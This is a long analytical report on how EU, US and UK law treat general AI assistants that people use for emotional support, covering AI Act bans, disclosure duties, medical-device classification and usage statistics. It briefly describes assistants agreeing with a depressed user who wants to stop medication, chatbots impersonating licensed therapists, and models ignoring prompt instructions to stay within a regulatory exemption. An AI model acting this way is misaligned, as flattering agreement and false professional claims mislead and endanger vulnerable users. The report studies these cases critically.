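Article 25 has little effect on emotional support. A person who confides in an assistant at home has not changed its purpose in the legal sense. An employer that offered the assistant to its staff as a confidential listener could be giving it a new purpose, but this would not normally be a high-risk one. The article would matter if a company repackaged the assistant as a treatment for depression and the result was a medical device that needed an outside assessment.

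### Bans that depend on effects

Intended purpose matters much less for the practices the Act prohibits. Article 5(1)(a) bans AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. Article 5(1)(b) bans systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to a person's age, disability or specific social or economic situation. Both bans apply if the system has "the objective, or the effect" of materially distorting someone's behaviour in a way that causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm.

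The Future of Life Institute concludes that an authority could ban a general assistant under Article 5(1)(b) even if its provider never intended the harmful behaviour. The Commission's separate guidelines on prohibited practices support this reading, since they make providers responsible for keeping systems off the market that are reasonably likely to behave in a prohibited way. One of the Commission's examples is a therapeutic chatbot that exploits the limited intellectual capacities of people with mental disabilities to sell them expensive medical products.

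This rule would be hard to apply to the invented assistant, although it seems the natural one for an assistant that people have begun to use in unexpected ways. If a user with depression wants to stop taking medication, the assistant agrees, and the user becomes seriously ill, an authority could probably show significant harm, and perhaps a distorted decision. It would also have to show that the assistant exploited a vulnerability that the Act covers, and the word "exploit" fits poorly when a system agrees with nearly everyone. Long-lasting depression may be a disability, but the Act does not list loneliness, unless it counts as part of a person's social situation.

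Article 5(1)(a) is similarly limited. It covers unintended effects on the user, but only if the technique is subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive. An assistant that gives bad advice in a friendly tone may use none of these techniques. The bans therefore best fit products that exploit vulnerable users, and they probably do not cover most products that merely serve such users badly.

The 2026 amendments added bans on AI systems that generate sexual images of real people without their consent or material showing child sexual abuse. These bans have applied since December 2, 2026, and they have a more precise test for products with many uses. A provider breaks the law if it markets a system whose intended purpose is to make such material. It also breaks the law if two things are true:

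- the system's design, training or capabilities make such material a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome", without significant technical modification;
- the system lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards to prevent this reliably and to correct misuse that the provider observes or others report.

This test applies to a general image generator even if it is advertised for holiday cards. The provider must also respond to how people use the product, which the high-risk classification does not require. So the EU can write rules for general products that don't depend on how those products are marketed.

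Such a rule would be harder to write for emotional harm. An official can ask an image generator for a banned picture, see whether it produces one, and repeat the request to check the result. If a user becomes dependent on an assistant over six months of conversation, nobody can repeat those six months to see whether it happens again. The same assistant may also have helped somebody else.

### The duty to disclose

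Most general assistants are neither banned nor clearly high-risk, but Article 50 applies to them in any case. Since August 2, 2026, it has required providers to make sure people know they are dealing with an AI system, unless this would be obvious in the circumstances to someone "reasonably well-informed, observant and circumspect".

The Future of Life Institute argues that providers should not rely on this exception too readily. Children, older people and others who may be vulnerable will foreseeably use general assistants, and they may not recognise what is obvious to an engineer.

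Under the Commission's guidelines on Article 50, a provider can usually meet the duty by having its chatbot identify itself as AI at the start of each conversation. But in a long conversation with a user who is distressed or at risk of becoming attached, the provider may have to repeat the disclosure. How people use an assistant can therefore add to the provider's duties without changing the assistant's class.

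The extra duty is a small one, though, because Article 50 does not regulate what the assistant tells people about their medication.

The AI Office enforces these duties for a company that runs an assistant on its own model, but national authorities remain responsible for medical devices and other products covered by Annex I. If a general assistant turned out to be a medical device, both its classification and its regulator would change.

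### The Commission's review of therapy chatbots

The European Commission must consider every year whether to change the lists of prohibited practices or high-risk uses. It published its first assessment, *Report adopted pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689*, in May 2026. One Member State had asked whether self-help therapy chatbots should be high-risk when they are not medical devices. Companies present these chatbots as wellbeing tools, but the chatbots can influence people's decisions about their mental health and may process sensitive data.

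The Commission decided to monitor the chatbots and leave the list in Annex III unchanged. It noted that some are medical devices under existing law and that Article 5 may ban the most harmful ones. Most of the others do not fit any use listed there. For these, the Commission suggested that the disclosure duty may reduce some of the risk, and it said it would see how the existing rules work in practice before considering an amendment.

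Emotion recognition is the one exception among the uses in Annex III, so a self-help chatbot is high-risk if its provider intends it to recognise emotions. The Act defines emotion recognition as identifying or inferring emotions or intentions from biometric data, such as a person's face or voice. heise online's *Brussels Orders Algorithms*, a news report on the draft guidelines, gives the example of a smartwatch that detects its owner's feelings while tracking heart rate.

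This exception leads to some odd results. If a user types "I can't stop crying" into a text assistant, the assistant can infer sadness from the words, but words alone are not biometric data. If the provider adds a voice mode designed to notice trembling in the user's voice, the assistant becomes high-risk, even though it might be safer because it could recognise distress the user had not put into words. Paragraph 12 might also make a voice assistant high-risk even if it was not designed to recognise emotion, provided that it can judge mood from tone and its provider promises help with anything without excluding emotion recognition.

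Concern about AI companions and mental-support chatbots also came up repeatedly in the 547 responses to the Commission's public consultation in June and July 2025. But only about 20% of respondents suggested additions to Annex III or questioned its scope, and seven Member States wrote that they saw no need to amend it.

The Commission had reasons for waiting, as the high-risk rules did not yet apply and most of the Member States that took part considered changes premature. Article 7 also allows the Commission to add a new use only if it poses a risk at least equal to that of the uses already listed, so public concern and new technology are not enough. If the Commission added every product that worried people, the high-risk class would soon stop distinguishing high-risk uses from others.

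Still, the Commission left part of the question unanswered. The Member State asked whether therapy chatbots *ought* to be high-risk, and the Commission mainly explained that most of them are not on the current list. It did compare risks for independent-learning software, finding them lower in most cases than for the listed uses, but it reached no such conclusion about therapy chatbots.

Waiting for the high-risk rules to apply in December 2027 may not help much either. Experience with high-risk systems such as recruitment software will reveal little about chatbots outside that class, because the providers of those chatbots will not have to keep the same logs and documents or report incidents under the same rules. Reports of serious incidents involving the most capable models will provide some evidence, but a small company's therapy app may run on a less capable model.

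The Commission also looked for evidence in a database of AI incidents run by the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries. It sorted 3,791 incidents reported between January 2024 and May 2025, and examined about 30% of them more closely. From this work, it flagged sexual deepfakes, scams and political disinformation as problems. But the database draws mostly on media reports, which are more likely to cover a fake video of a politician than a person whose depression slowly gets worse. The period it covered also ended almost a year before the Commission published its assessment.

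The next annual assessment was due in 2026, and the Commission promised to pay particular attention to the products it had flagged. When it considers adding to the list under Article 7, it must weigh how widely people use a system or are likely to use it, and how much harm the system has caused or could cause. Actual use can therefore influence what the Commission adds to the list, but it does not determine whether the list covers a particular assistant.

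However, the Commission can add a use on its own only if the use belongs to one of the eight existing areas, and mental health is not one of them. It might try to fit therapy chatbots under essential services, but the current uses in that area mostly concern decisions about who receives a service, such as a loan or a welfare benefit. Adding an area would require the European Parliament and the Council to amend the Act, and the Commission does not have to review the list of areas until August 2, 2028.

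## Medical purpose: when conversation counts as treatment

A therapy chatbot can still be high-risk under the AI Act if it is a medical device. A medical device must have a medical purpose, which roughly means that its maker intends it to diagnose, prevent, monitor, treat or alleviate a disease.

Conversation is hard to sort this way because the same ordinary words can be friendly advice or treatment. Suppose a user tells the invented assistant that everything has felt pointless lately, and it answers, "Plan one small thing you used to enjoy for tomorrow morning, and tell me how it goes." A friend or a wellbeing app might say the same. But therapists also set this task for patients with depression as part of behavioural activation, a treatment that brings rewarding activities back into their lives.

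### The EU: what the maker claims

Under the EU's Medical Device Regulation (MDR), software is a medical device if its manufacturer intends it for a medical purpose. Ebers (2024), in *AI Robotics in Healthcare*, explains that the manufacturer's labelling, instructions and advertising determine this purpose, much as they determine intended purpose under the AI Act. Software that only stores or displays patient data is not a medical device. Recital 19 of the MDR also excludes lifestyle and wellbeing products, such as apps that give nutrition tips or record a user's weight.

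Manufacturers therefore have a great deal of control over whether device law applies to them, and Ebers reports that more and more of them label their products non-medical to avoid it. Germany's Federal Supreme Court limited this control in a case about ActiveTwo, a system for recording brain activity. It ruled that a manufacturer may restrict its product to certain purposes only if the restriction is comprehensible and not arbitrary. Otherwise, the product's objective purpose is decisive. The EU's Court of Justice has regularly emphasised the purpose the manufacturer intends for its product, but when Ebers was writing it had not yet heard a case in which a manufacturer seemed to be evading the MDR.

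The hypothetical assistant would probably not be a device even under the German limit. Its provider sells it for writing and coding, and nearly everyone uses it for those tasks, so the restriction is hardly arbitrary. The argument for classifying a product as a device would be much stronger for an app that led users through an eight-week course on depression and scored their symptoms each week, but carried a notice that it was not for treating depression.

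The MDR puts software that counts as a device in one of four classes: I, IIa, IIb or III. Under Rule 11, software belongs in class IIa if it provides information that people use to make decisions about diagnosis or treatment. It belongs in class IIb if those decisions could cause a serious deterioration in someone's health, and in class III if they could cause death or irreversible harm. Software that monitors bodily processes is in class IIa or IIb, and all other software is in class I.

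A chatbot for treating depression would probably be in class IIa at least. A regulator could argue for class III, since bad advice might contribute to a suicidal patient's death. The maker could argue for class I by saying that the chatbot delivers exercises and does not inform treatment decisions. That argument would be hard to defend if the chatbot chose exercises to suit each patient's symptoms.

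The class also affects whether an AI system is high-risk under the AI Act. Manufacturers can generally assess class I software themselves, but software in class IIa or above needs an outside assessment, and that requirement makes an AI system high-risk. As Ebers points out, the same product can therefore be medium-risk under the MDR and high-risk under the AI Act.

The 2026 amendments to the AI Act left this link in place. They narrowed the definition of a safety component, but that makes little difference to a therapy chatbot, which would be the device itself rather than a component.

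*Regulatory Boundaries in the Age of Health AI*, a note from the Austrian law firm DORDA, mentions that the Commission has proposed amendments to clarify how the MDR classifies software. If a reform moved some therapy chatbots down to class I, they would also leave the AI Act's high-risk class, without any change to the Act.

### The United States: what the maker claims and knows

US law similarly defines a device as a product intended to diagnose, cure, mitigate, treat or prevent disease. It excludes software that encourages a healthy lifestyle and is unrelated to a disease or condition.

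The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, also has a general wellness policy, under which it does not enforce device rules for low-risk products whose makers claim only wellness benefits, such as relaxation, better sleep or stress management. A maker can mention certain chronic diseases if doctors widely accept that a healthy lifestyle helps people avoid them or live well with them, but it cannot claim that its product treats an anxiety disorder. The FDA revised the policy in January 2026, mainly to give more freedom to wearable products that estimate measurements such as blood pressure. Products must still be low-risk and make only wellness claims, so the revision changed little for companies that make chatbots.

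The FDA places some software between wellness products and fully regulated devices: it may be a device, but the agency chooses not to regulate it actively. One of the FDA's examples is an app that offers a "Skill of the Day" to help people with diagnosed depression or anxiety maintain their coping skills. The assistant's sentence about planning something enjoyable could easily appear in such an app.

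The US and EU rules differ most in how they treat a maker's knowledge of how people use its product. The FDA's regulation on intended use lets the agency infer a company's intent from the company's statements, the product's design and the circumstances of its distribution. Those circumstances can include people using the product, with the company's knowledge, for a purpose for which it is neither labeled nor advertised.

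In 2021 the FDA clarified that a company does not intend a new use for its device merely because it knows that health-care providers use or prescribe the device for that purpose. The rule covers devices that the FDA has already authorised or exempted from review. The invented assistant is not an authorised device, and the people who confide in it are not health-care providers, so the company offering it could not rely on the wording of this rule.

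If 100,000 people discuss their depression with an assistant every night, the FDA could use the logs as evidence that the provider intends the assistant for medical use, but this evidence would not be conclusive. The provider would answer that it advertises a writing and coding assistant and that 99.9% of its users come for other reasons. In practice, the FDA has relied mainly on what companies say about their products. The logs would hardly count under the EU's definition, which rests on the manufacturer's own materials.

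The US approach can discourage providers from monitoring these users' mental health. If a provider added a weekly depression questionnaire to help them, the FDA could treat that design choice as further evidence that the company intends a medical use. Leaving the assistant unchanged carries less legal risk, even if the questionnaire would have identified people who were getting worse.

### The United Kingdom: the same test, under strain

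UK device law, like the EU's, starts from the purpose the manufacturer states in its labelling, instructions and promotional material. The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), which enforces the law, held a workshop in February 2026 on how this applies to products built on language models. The MHRA's *Insights from the AI Airlock Phase 2 Simulation Workshop* reports the views of participants from industry, the health service, universities and elsewhere, and does not represent the agency's policy.

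Participants also discussed Nu, a health coach that Numan currently offers as a wellness tool. Numan was planning to have Nu explain users' blood test results. Participants thought Nu would approach the boundary between wellness and medical purpose when it began to interpret a person's medical data in order to manage, diagnose or treat a condition, or when Numan claimed that it could. They also found that context can change whether simple advice is medical. Telling someone to walk 10,000 steps a day is usually a lifestyle tip, but they felt it could be medical advice for a patient taking medication for obesity.

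The participants also thought the wording of the output mattered. They regarded "You have this disease" as medical advice, but not "You may have this disease", because the second leaves the decision to the user. This distinction seems too easy to exploit. A company could instruct its model to put "may" in every diagnosis, and a frightened user might act on either sentence.

The participants felt that a disclaimer such as "Not a substitute for a doctor's advice" was insufficient, and that a product's actual functions and risks should decide whether it is a device. They wanted to go further than the law, which, as the MHRA explains in the same document, goes by the manufacturer's intended purpose.

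### One sentence under each regime

The table applies the three sets of rules to the sentence about planning something enjoyable. The provider sells the assistant for everyday wellbeing in the middle column and as a treatment for depression in the last.

| Jurisdiction | "For everyday wellbeing" | "A treatment for depression" |
|---|---|---|
| EU | Not a medical device; under the AI Act, the duty to disclose that it is AI still applies | A medical device, probably in class IIa or above, and therefore high-risk under the AI Act from August 2028 |
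| US | Outside FDA regulation if the product is low-risk | A medical device that would normally need FDA authorisation before sale |
| UK | Not a medical device | A medical device, though possibly in Class I, where the manufacturer declares the class itself |

The three jurisdictions largely agree on this question, and in all of them the provider's marketing determines whether conversation counts as treatment. This approach is defensible up to a point, because a false promise of treatment can do harm even when the advice is harmless. A person who buys a treatment for depression may stop looking for another one.

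But the invented assistant fits neither column, because its provider says nothing about mood. Suppose a user says a doctor has diagnosed them with depression, asks what to do, and gets the sentence about tomorrow morning. The medical context came from the user, and EU and UK law don't normally treat a user's words as evidence of the manufacturer's purpose. In the US, if the provider knew of many such conversations, the FDA could argue that it intended a medical use, but that argument might not succeed.

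### The case for classifying by function

Some researchers think that a general chatbot should count as a device if it behaves like one. TU Dresden's *Virtual companions, real responsibility* (2025) presents two papers by researchers at the German university and their colleagues. One of them, by Ostermann and four co-authors, argues that language models which provide therapy-like functions need regulation as medical devices. The reasoning has roughly four steps:

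1. Governments regulate medical devices because bad diagnosis and treatment can injure patients.
2. The injury is the same whatever the maker wrote on the label.
3. General chatbots produce output that works as diagnosis or treatment.
4. Disclaimers do not reliably prevent this output or stop people from acting on it.

If all four are true, a rule based on labels leaves out products that create the risk the rule exists to control.

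Device law exists to protect patients. Labels usually make little difference, but an honest one can change who uses a product and how much they trust it. A person who knows that an assistant was built for coding may check its medical advice with a pharmacist. Many others probably won't, especially if the assistant has been right about everything else.

In *Unregulated large language models produce medical device-like output*, Weissman, Mankowitz and Kanter (2025) tested whether GPT-4 and Llama-3 would stay within a US exemption from medical device regulation. The exemption covers some software that supports clinicians' decisions, provided that clinicians can review the basis for its recommendations and don't have to rely on them. The researchers instructed the models to follow the FDA's criteria for the exemption, then gave them clinical scenarios, including emergencies. Both models still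 readily produced the kind of decision support that the FDA would regulate as a device.

The experiment shows that an instruction in a prompt did not reliably keep these two models' output within the non-device category. Both models are now old, and newer ones may follow such instructions better. The scenarios concerned clinical decisions, so the results provide little evidence about whether months of supportive conversation amount to treatment. Ostermann and colleagues come closer to that case. According to TU Dresden, they show that some chatbots give therapy-like guidance or even impersonate licensed clinicians without any regulatory approval. The case for regulation is strongest when a chatbot calls itself a licensed therapist, because the user then receives a medical claim regardless of what is on the company's website.

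The main objection to the four steps is that the law, at least in Europe, depends on what the maker claims and not on what the product can do. DORDA disagrees, arguing that EU regulators infer intended purpose from actual behaviour, so a chatbot that suggests diagnoses or influences treatment is a medical device regardless of its disclaimer. Ebers' account is more convincing because it follows the wording of the MDR and the Court of Justice's decisions, both of which refer to the manufacturer's purpose. DORDA's position is closer to what the German court does when a manufacturer's restriction is arbitrary. The four steps are therefore more useful as an argument for changing the law than as a description of it.

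A reform that classified AI models as medical devices based on what they can do would cover too many products. Nearly every capable assistant can discuss symptoms and suggest coping exercises, so nearly all of them would qualify, including one that an accountant uses only for spreadsheets. A test based on what the product regularly does for its users would be narrower, but regulators could apply it only once they had evidence from the provider's logs.

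Current device law also fits general assistants poorly. Ebers explains that assessment bodies require manufacturers to freeze the software before it is examined, and that a significant later change can require a new assessment, but companies update general assistants often. The rules also concentrate on physical harm. Ebers finds no established standards for the mental health risks of interacting with AI, so an assistant could pass an assessment and still make some users more dependent on it.

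Ebers attributes part of this problem to Europe's separate rules for medical products and medical practice. EU device law covers the physical hazards of products, while national rules govern what doctors and therapists do for patients. A chatbot that conducts therapy is a product doing a practitioner's work, so neither set of rules fully covers it. Ebers supports holding such systems to standards like those for health professionals. Some US states have taken a similar approach by restricting AI therapy itself.

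TU Dresden also sets out safeguards for general models that are not approved for mental health. These models should clearly state that they are not approved medical tools, never impersonate a therapist, keep to basic non-medical information, and guide users to professional help when they need it. The researchers want simple, openly available tools so that anyone can keep testing whether chatbots meet these standards. They also recommend age checks and a mandatory risk assessment before release.

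Their most unusual proposal is a "Guardian Angel", an independent AI that would monitor conversations in applications that remember their users. It could warn a user about a dangerous pattern or point to sources of help. This suits gradual harm better than a one-time test because it could detect that someone's messages had grown darker over two months. But it would have to read some of people's most private conversations, and its errors could frighten or annoy the users it is meant to protect.

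These safeguards would let a company choose between seeking approval and keeping its product out of therapy. Participants at the MHRA workshop similarly made a strong recommendation that unregulated language models stop giving medical advice. Some of them had a commercial interest in this, since users who find a regulated product too restrictive can turn to a general assistant without those limits. A complete ban would also have drawbacks for users. Someone who asks at 3 a.m. whether two medicines are safe together may have nobody else to ask, and a refusal could be more dangerous than a fairly reliable answer.

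### The FDA's meeting and its "competency" idea

The FDA's Digital Health Advisory Committee discussed therapy chatbots at a public meeting on November 6, 2025. The topic was generative AI in "digital mental health medical devices", which the FDA's *24 Hour Summary of the Digital Health Advisory Committee* (2025) defines as products or functions intended to diagnose, cure, mitigate, treat or prevent a psychiatric condition. The definition includes products that help patients reach mental-health professionals.

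The committee considered a hypothetical prescription chatbot that provides therapy to adults with major depression, and how the risks would change if a company sold it without a prescription or offered it to children. At the time, the FDA had not authorised any generative AI device for mental health. *FDA panel reviews AI tools for mental health use*, from Becker's Behavioral Health, also notes that the FDA does not regulate most AI mental-health tools already available.

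According to FDA's *Digital Health Advisory Committee (DHAC) Meeting Brief Summary* (2025), the chair, Ami Bhatt, said at the start that the meeting would not focus on broadly available generative AI tools. The committee's advice therefore concerned products whose makers accept that they are treating patients. It would not apply to the invented assistant unless the provider or the FDA first decided it was a device.

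On August 18, 2026, the FDA published a discussion paper on generative AI in all kinds of medical devices. The paper contains 26 questions for the public and is neither draft nor final guidance (Lenz, 2026, *Regulating a Moving Target*). The FDA accepted comments until October 19 and received hundreds (Reuter, 2026, *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?*).

The paper proposes judging each function of a device on two scales. According to the law firm Covington (2026), the first is how strongly the software directs people toward an action, or takes that action itself, and the second is how serious the consequences would be if someone relied on a wrong output. "Plan one small thing you used to enjoy" would score low on both scales, while "Stop taking your tablets tonight" would score high on both, because it is a direct instruction and sudden withdrawal can be dangerous. A chatbot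 might produce both sentences within five minutes, so its maker would have to plan for the second even if the first was far more typical.

The paper also suggests a new way to test these devices before sale. Nobody can check every sentence a chatbot might produce, so the FDA is considering a "competency" assessment modelled on how doctors train. According to Katten (2026), another law firm, the device would first take benchmark tests outside the clinic, and its performance would then be confirmed in clinical use. A therapy chatbot might first have to respond well to thousands of simulated patients, including some who hide suicidal thoughts, and then do the same with real patients.

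The comparison with doctors is sensible for a product that must handle almost anything a patient might raise. It fits less well after approval, because a company can replace the model behind a chatbot between one conversation and the next, while a doctor's judgement rarely changes overnight. Katten notes that manufacturers may have to monitor the underlying foundation model (the general model on which they built the device) as well as their own version. Monitoring would matter even more if the FDA adopted another idea in the paper. Crowell & Moring's *FDA Seeks Input for Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026) describes this idea as accepting more uncertainty before sale in return for more monitoring afterwards. Patients would get useful devices sooner, but some would be using them while evidence was still being collected.

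The FDA also asks about "master files", in which the developer of a foundation model could give the agency information that device makers rely on in their applications. Applied Clinical Trials (2026) reports that filing one would not authorise the model for any medical use, and that each device maker would still have to show that its own product is safe and effective. A developer could therefore file information about its model for other companies' therapy devices while its own general assistant, which runs on the same model, remained unregulated.

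### The UK National Commission's recommendations

The UK is considering changes to the definition of a device. In September 2025 the MHRA set up an independent National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare. The commission gathered evidence from more than 12,000 people and published 44 recommendations on September 10, 2026. The government accepted all of them on October 6, according to the MHRA's *Government Response to the National Commission's Recommendations* (2026).

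The National Commission into the Regulation of AI found that many manufacturers declare their own AI products Class I, which leaves regulators with a limited understanding of the risks and benefits. HTN's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI recommendations for shared responsibility* reports that the Commission wants a better classification system and an updated definition of a medical device, to make clearer when the law covers software. Better classification could mean an outside check before release for a chatbot sold as a treatment for depression. The updated definition is more important for general assistants, because only a new definition could make one a device if its provider makes no medical claim.

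Other recommendations concern what happens after a product reaches patients. New AI models would start under close supervision and gain fuller authorisation as evidence of their safety built up. *Independent Commission led by NHS doctors sets out blueprint* (2026), the official announcement, compares this system to learner drivers' L-plates. Manufacturers would monitor their devices continuously, the public could look up safety problems, and the MHRA would have stronger powers to enforce the rules.

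The Commission also recommends that the MHRA "consider a function-based approach" to software and AI devices (Robinson, 2026, *MHRA Sets Out 44 AI Recommendations for UK Healthcare*). This sounds like what the workshop participants and the Dresden researchers want, but it commits the MHRA only to considering the idea, and it applies to products that are already medical devices. It may simply mean that the MHRA would regulate each function of a complex device according to its risk.

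Regulating one function and leaving the other alone would work well for an app with a symptom checker on one screen and a step counter on another. In a general assistant, coding help and conversation about depression share the same text box and model, and often the same chat. Someone would have to decide which function each sentence belonged to before the MHRA could regulate only one of them.

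## Use drift: how often people seek emotional support from general assistants, and what follows

Developers can count conversations about depression separately from those about coding by having a language model label a large sample, so that no employee needs to read them. For Claude, the main counts are in Anthropic's *How people use Claude for support, advice, and companionship* (2025) and *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026). For ChatGPT, *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) sorted messages by topic, and OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimated how many users show signs of a crisis. Surveys are another source, and *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (Shi, Fang and colleagues, 2026) cites a figure of about 25% for people who report using AI for emotional support.

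| Source | Share of what | What counts | Figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survey figure cited by Shi and colleagues | People | Any reported use of AI for emotional support | About 25% |
| Anthropic, March and April 2026 | Conversations, with each user counted once | Asking what to do in one's personal life | About 6% |
| Anthropic, April 2025 | Conversations | Personal exchanges with an emotional or psychological motive | 2.9% |
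| Chatterji and colleagues, May 2024 to June 2025 | Messages | Relationships and personal reflection | 1.9% |
| OpenAI, October 2025 | Users active in a given week | Explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% |
| OpenAI, October 2025 | Users active in a given week | Signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% |
| OpenAI, October 2025 | Users active in a given week | Possible signs of psychosis or mania | 0.07% |

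The largest figure is more than 300 times the smallest, yet all of them could be right.

### What the classifiers look for

Anthropic's 2025 study began with 4,459,238 conversations from Claude's free and Pro plans, according to its appendix. The researchers removed requests for stories and other content because those users were treating Claude as a tool. They classed 131,484 conversations (2.9%) as "affective", meaning personal exchanges motivated by an emotional or psychological need. Most of these were about coaching or relationships with other people, so the category includes someone rehearsing an awkward talk with a manager as well as someone in despair. Companionship and roleplay together made up less than 0.5% of all conversations.

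The ChatGPT figure is narrower in one respect. Chatterji and colleagues took one message from each of about 1.1 million conversations and gave it a single topic. "Relationships and personal reflection" was a separate topic from "health, fitness, beauty, or self-care", so a user who asked about stopping antidepressants might not be counted in the 1.9%. The sample also left out users who gave their age as under 18, had opted out of sharing their messages for training, or were not logged in. It excluded deleted conversations too, which probably include some of the most private ones.

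Even so, 1.9% is a lot of messages. Users were sending ChatGPT about 18 billion a week by July 2025, and at that rate

18,000,000,000 × 0.019 = 342,000,000

of them each week would concern relationships and personal reflection.

Chatterji and colleagues contrast their result with another 2025 study, by Zao-Sanders, which ranked therapy and companionship as the most common use of generative AI. Zao-Sanders collected examples from Reddit, Quora and online articles. People are more likely to post about a chatbot that helped them through a divorce than about one that fixed a spreadsheet, so the logs are better evidence of how common emotional-support use is.

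Anthropic's 2025 and 2026 studies don't establish whether emotional use of Claude has grown, because they used different definitions. The 2026 figure of 6% is about double the 2025 figure, but it covers people who asked what they personally should do, including about money and work. Of the 37,657 conversations that qualified, 27% concerned health and wellness, 26% careers, 12% relationships and 11% personal finance. Relationship guidance therefore made up about 0.7% of all the conversations in the sample.

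### Conversations, users and people

A quarter of people and 3% of conversations are compatible figures. Suppose that 1,000 people each have 40 conversations with an assistant in a year, and that 250 of them talk about their feelings in five of those conversations. The emotional share of all conversations is

(250 × 5) ÷ (1,000 × 40) = 1,250 ÷ 40,000 = 3.1%

although 25% of the people have used the assistant for support.

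The share of conversations that are emotional can also fall while more people confide in the product. If the programmers among the 1,000 start asking ten coding questions a day, the 3.1% shrinks even if nobody stops talking about their feelings. This makes it risky to compare companies, because an assistant that is popular with programmers will have a smaller share of emotional conversations for that reason alone. Chatterji and colleagues report that programming accounts for 4.2% of ChatGPT messages, while another study put it at 33% of work-related conversations with Claude.

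Survey wording can make AI use look more common than it is. The Center for Democracy and Technology, a US nonprofit, asked high-school students whether they or a friend had used AI in certain ways during the past school year. *Who profits when AI earns your trust?* (Goutbeek, 2026) reports that 42% said yes for AI as a friend and 19% for AI as a romantic partner. In a close group of ten students, if one had an AI partner, all ten could truthfully answer yes. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Reveals How (and Which) People Are Using ChatGPT* cites a Common Sense Media finding that about one in three teenagers use chatbots for social interaction and relationships. The ChatGPT study cannot be used to check this figure because it excluded users who said they were teenagers.

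The best measure of emotional-support use depends on what a regulator is deciding. The share of conversations shows what the product is mostly used for, while the number of people who rely on it for support is more useful for estimating harm. Ideally, developers would publish both, along with how often the same people return. Anthropic's 2025 study had no data on individual users over time, so it could not show whether 100 support conversations came from 100 people or from one.

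### Checking the 1.2 million

OpenAI published its crisis estimates as percentages. Australian Psychological Society's *ChatGPT sees one million users in mental distress* converts them into people, using a figure of more than 800 million weekly users:

800,000,000 × 0.0015 = 1,200,000

Each week, an estimated 1.2 million people had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and an estimated 560,000 had conversations with possible signs of psychosis or mania.

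The arithmetic is right, but both inputs are uncertain. Chatterji and colleagues counted 700 million weekly users at the end of July 2025, which would give 1.05 million. They also note that there are somewhat more accounts than people, since one person may have two.

The 0.15% is harder to check because a classifier produced it. OpenAI warns that when a condition is rare, even an accurate detector may flag more healthy people than sick ones. Suppose that 800,000 of the 800 million users really were planning suicide. A detector that caught 80% of them would find 640,000. If it also wrongly flagged 0.07% of the other 799.2 million, it would add about 560,000 more:

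640,000 + 560,000 = 1,200,000

The headline figure would be the same, but nearly half of the people counted would be included by mistake, and 160,000 people at risk would be left out. These error rates are hypothetical, but even small ones can matter a great deal here, and OpenAI says its estimates may change materially as its methods improve.

Adding the three groups together would also overstate the total, because OpenAI says that some users show more than one kind of risk. The sum is 0.37% of users, or almost three million people. If the separate estimates are right, the true total is between 1.2 million and three million.

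A weekly count doesn't show how many people are affected over a year. The yearly total would be 1.2 million if the same people returned every week, and about 62 million if the people were entirely new each week. A smaller group in prolonged distress would need different kinds of help from a much larger group who each had one bad week.

The figures measure how many people are exposed to ChatGPT's answers at a dangerous moment. ChatGPT has not necessarily harmed any of them. Every large population includes people in distress, and some of these users may have been safer for having talked to it. Determining whether the answers help or harm them requires other evidence.

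### How people come to confide in an assistant

ChatGPT logs provide the clearest evidence of a general shift in use. Between June 2024 and June 2025, the share of messages unrelated to work rose from 53% to 73%, which Chatterji and colleagues attribute mainly to existing users changing their habits. However, most of the new messages were not about feelings.

There is less evidence about emotional drift. Goutbeek writes that many people who come to treat an assistant as a therapist, friend or partner began by using it for productivity and slowly came to trust it. Part of his evidence comes from a Reddit forum for people with AI partners, who are not typical users. Anthropic noticed a similar change within single conversations. Long exchanges that began as coaching or counselling occasionally turned into companionship.

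Some people turn to AI because they cannot get a therapist, which is a common explanation for this use. Anthropic found users telling Claude that they could not reach or afford a professional. *I Just Don't Want to Be a Burden* (Varadarajan, Fishbein and colleagues, 2026) analysed Reddit posts about AI and distress, then surveyed 202 adults who had recent mental health concerns and had used AI for support. Most were already receiving clinical care, and the reason they gave most often for using AI was that they did not want to burden other people. More therapists would not remove that reason. The finding is limited by the sample, which was recruited online and included only people who already used AI for support.

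Emotional use also varies widely between users. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025) used automated classifiers to look for signs such as loneliness, vulnerability and dependence in more than three million conversations. It compared a random group of people who used ChatGPT's voice mode with "power users", who had been among the 1,000 heaviest voice users on at least one day. The power users' conversations contained more emotional signs on every measure. A small number of people accounted for a disproportionate share of these signs, so an average over all users would hide the people for whom emotional use matters most. In a survey of 4,076 users from the two groups, only a minority in either considered ChatGPT a friend.

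### A month with ChatGPT

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a 28-day randomised trial run jointly by MIT and OpenAI. The researchers asked 981 adults to talk to ChatGPT, then running on GPT-4o, for at least five minutes a day. They randomly assigned each person to one of nine groups, which combined a format (text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice) with a type of topic (personal, non-personal or a free choice). They measured loneliness, contact with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use, which roughly means compulsive use with bad consequences.

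Across all groups, participants ended the month slightly less lonely but also socialised slightly less. Every group used a chatbot, so both changes may have had other causes, such as holidays or the season.

The comparisons between groups are stronger evidence because participants were randomly assigned. After adjusting for time spent, people assigned personal topics ended up slightly lonelier than those who chose their own topics (by 0.03 on a scale from 1 to 4), but slightly less dependent on the chatbot (by 0.06 on a scale from 1 to 5). Voice users were somewhat less lonely and less dependent than text users, but these advantages faded among those who talked longest.

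The best-known result is that people who used ChatGPT more each day were lonelier, more dependent and less sociable at the end of the study. This does not show that heavier use made them lonelier, because the researchers did not assign the amount of use. They adjusted for how lonely people were at the start, but a breakup in the second week, for example, could have made someone lonelier and also led them to talk to ChatGPT more.

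The trial also did not include very heavy use. Participants averaged 5.32 minutes a day, and the heaviest user averaged under 28. Goutbeek puts the average for users of Character.AI, a companion service, at 93 minutes a day.

Shi and colleagues went back to the same 981 people and asked whether they would choose to talk to AI, a human, both or neither about personal issues.

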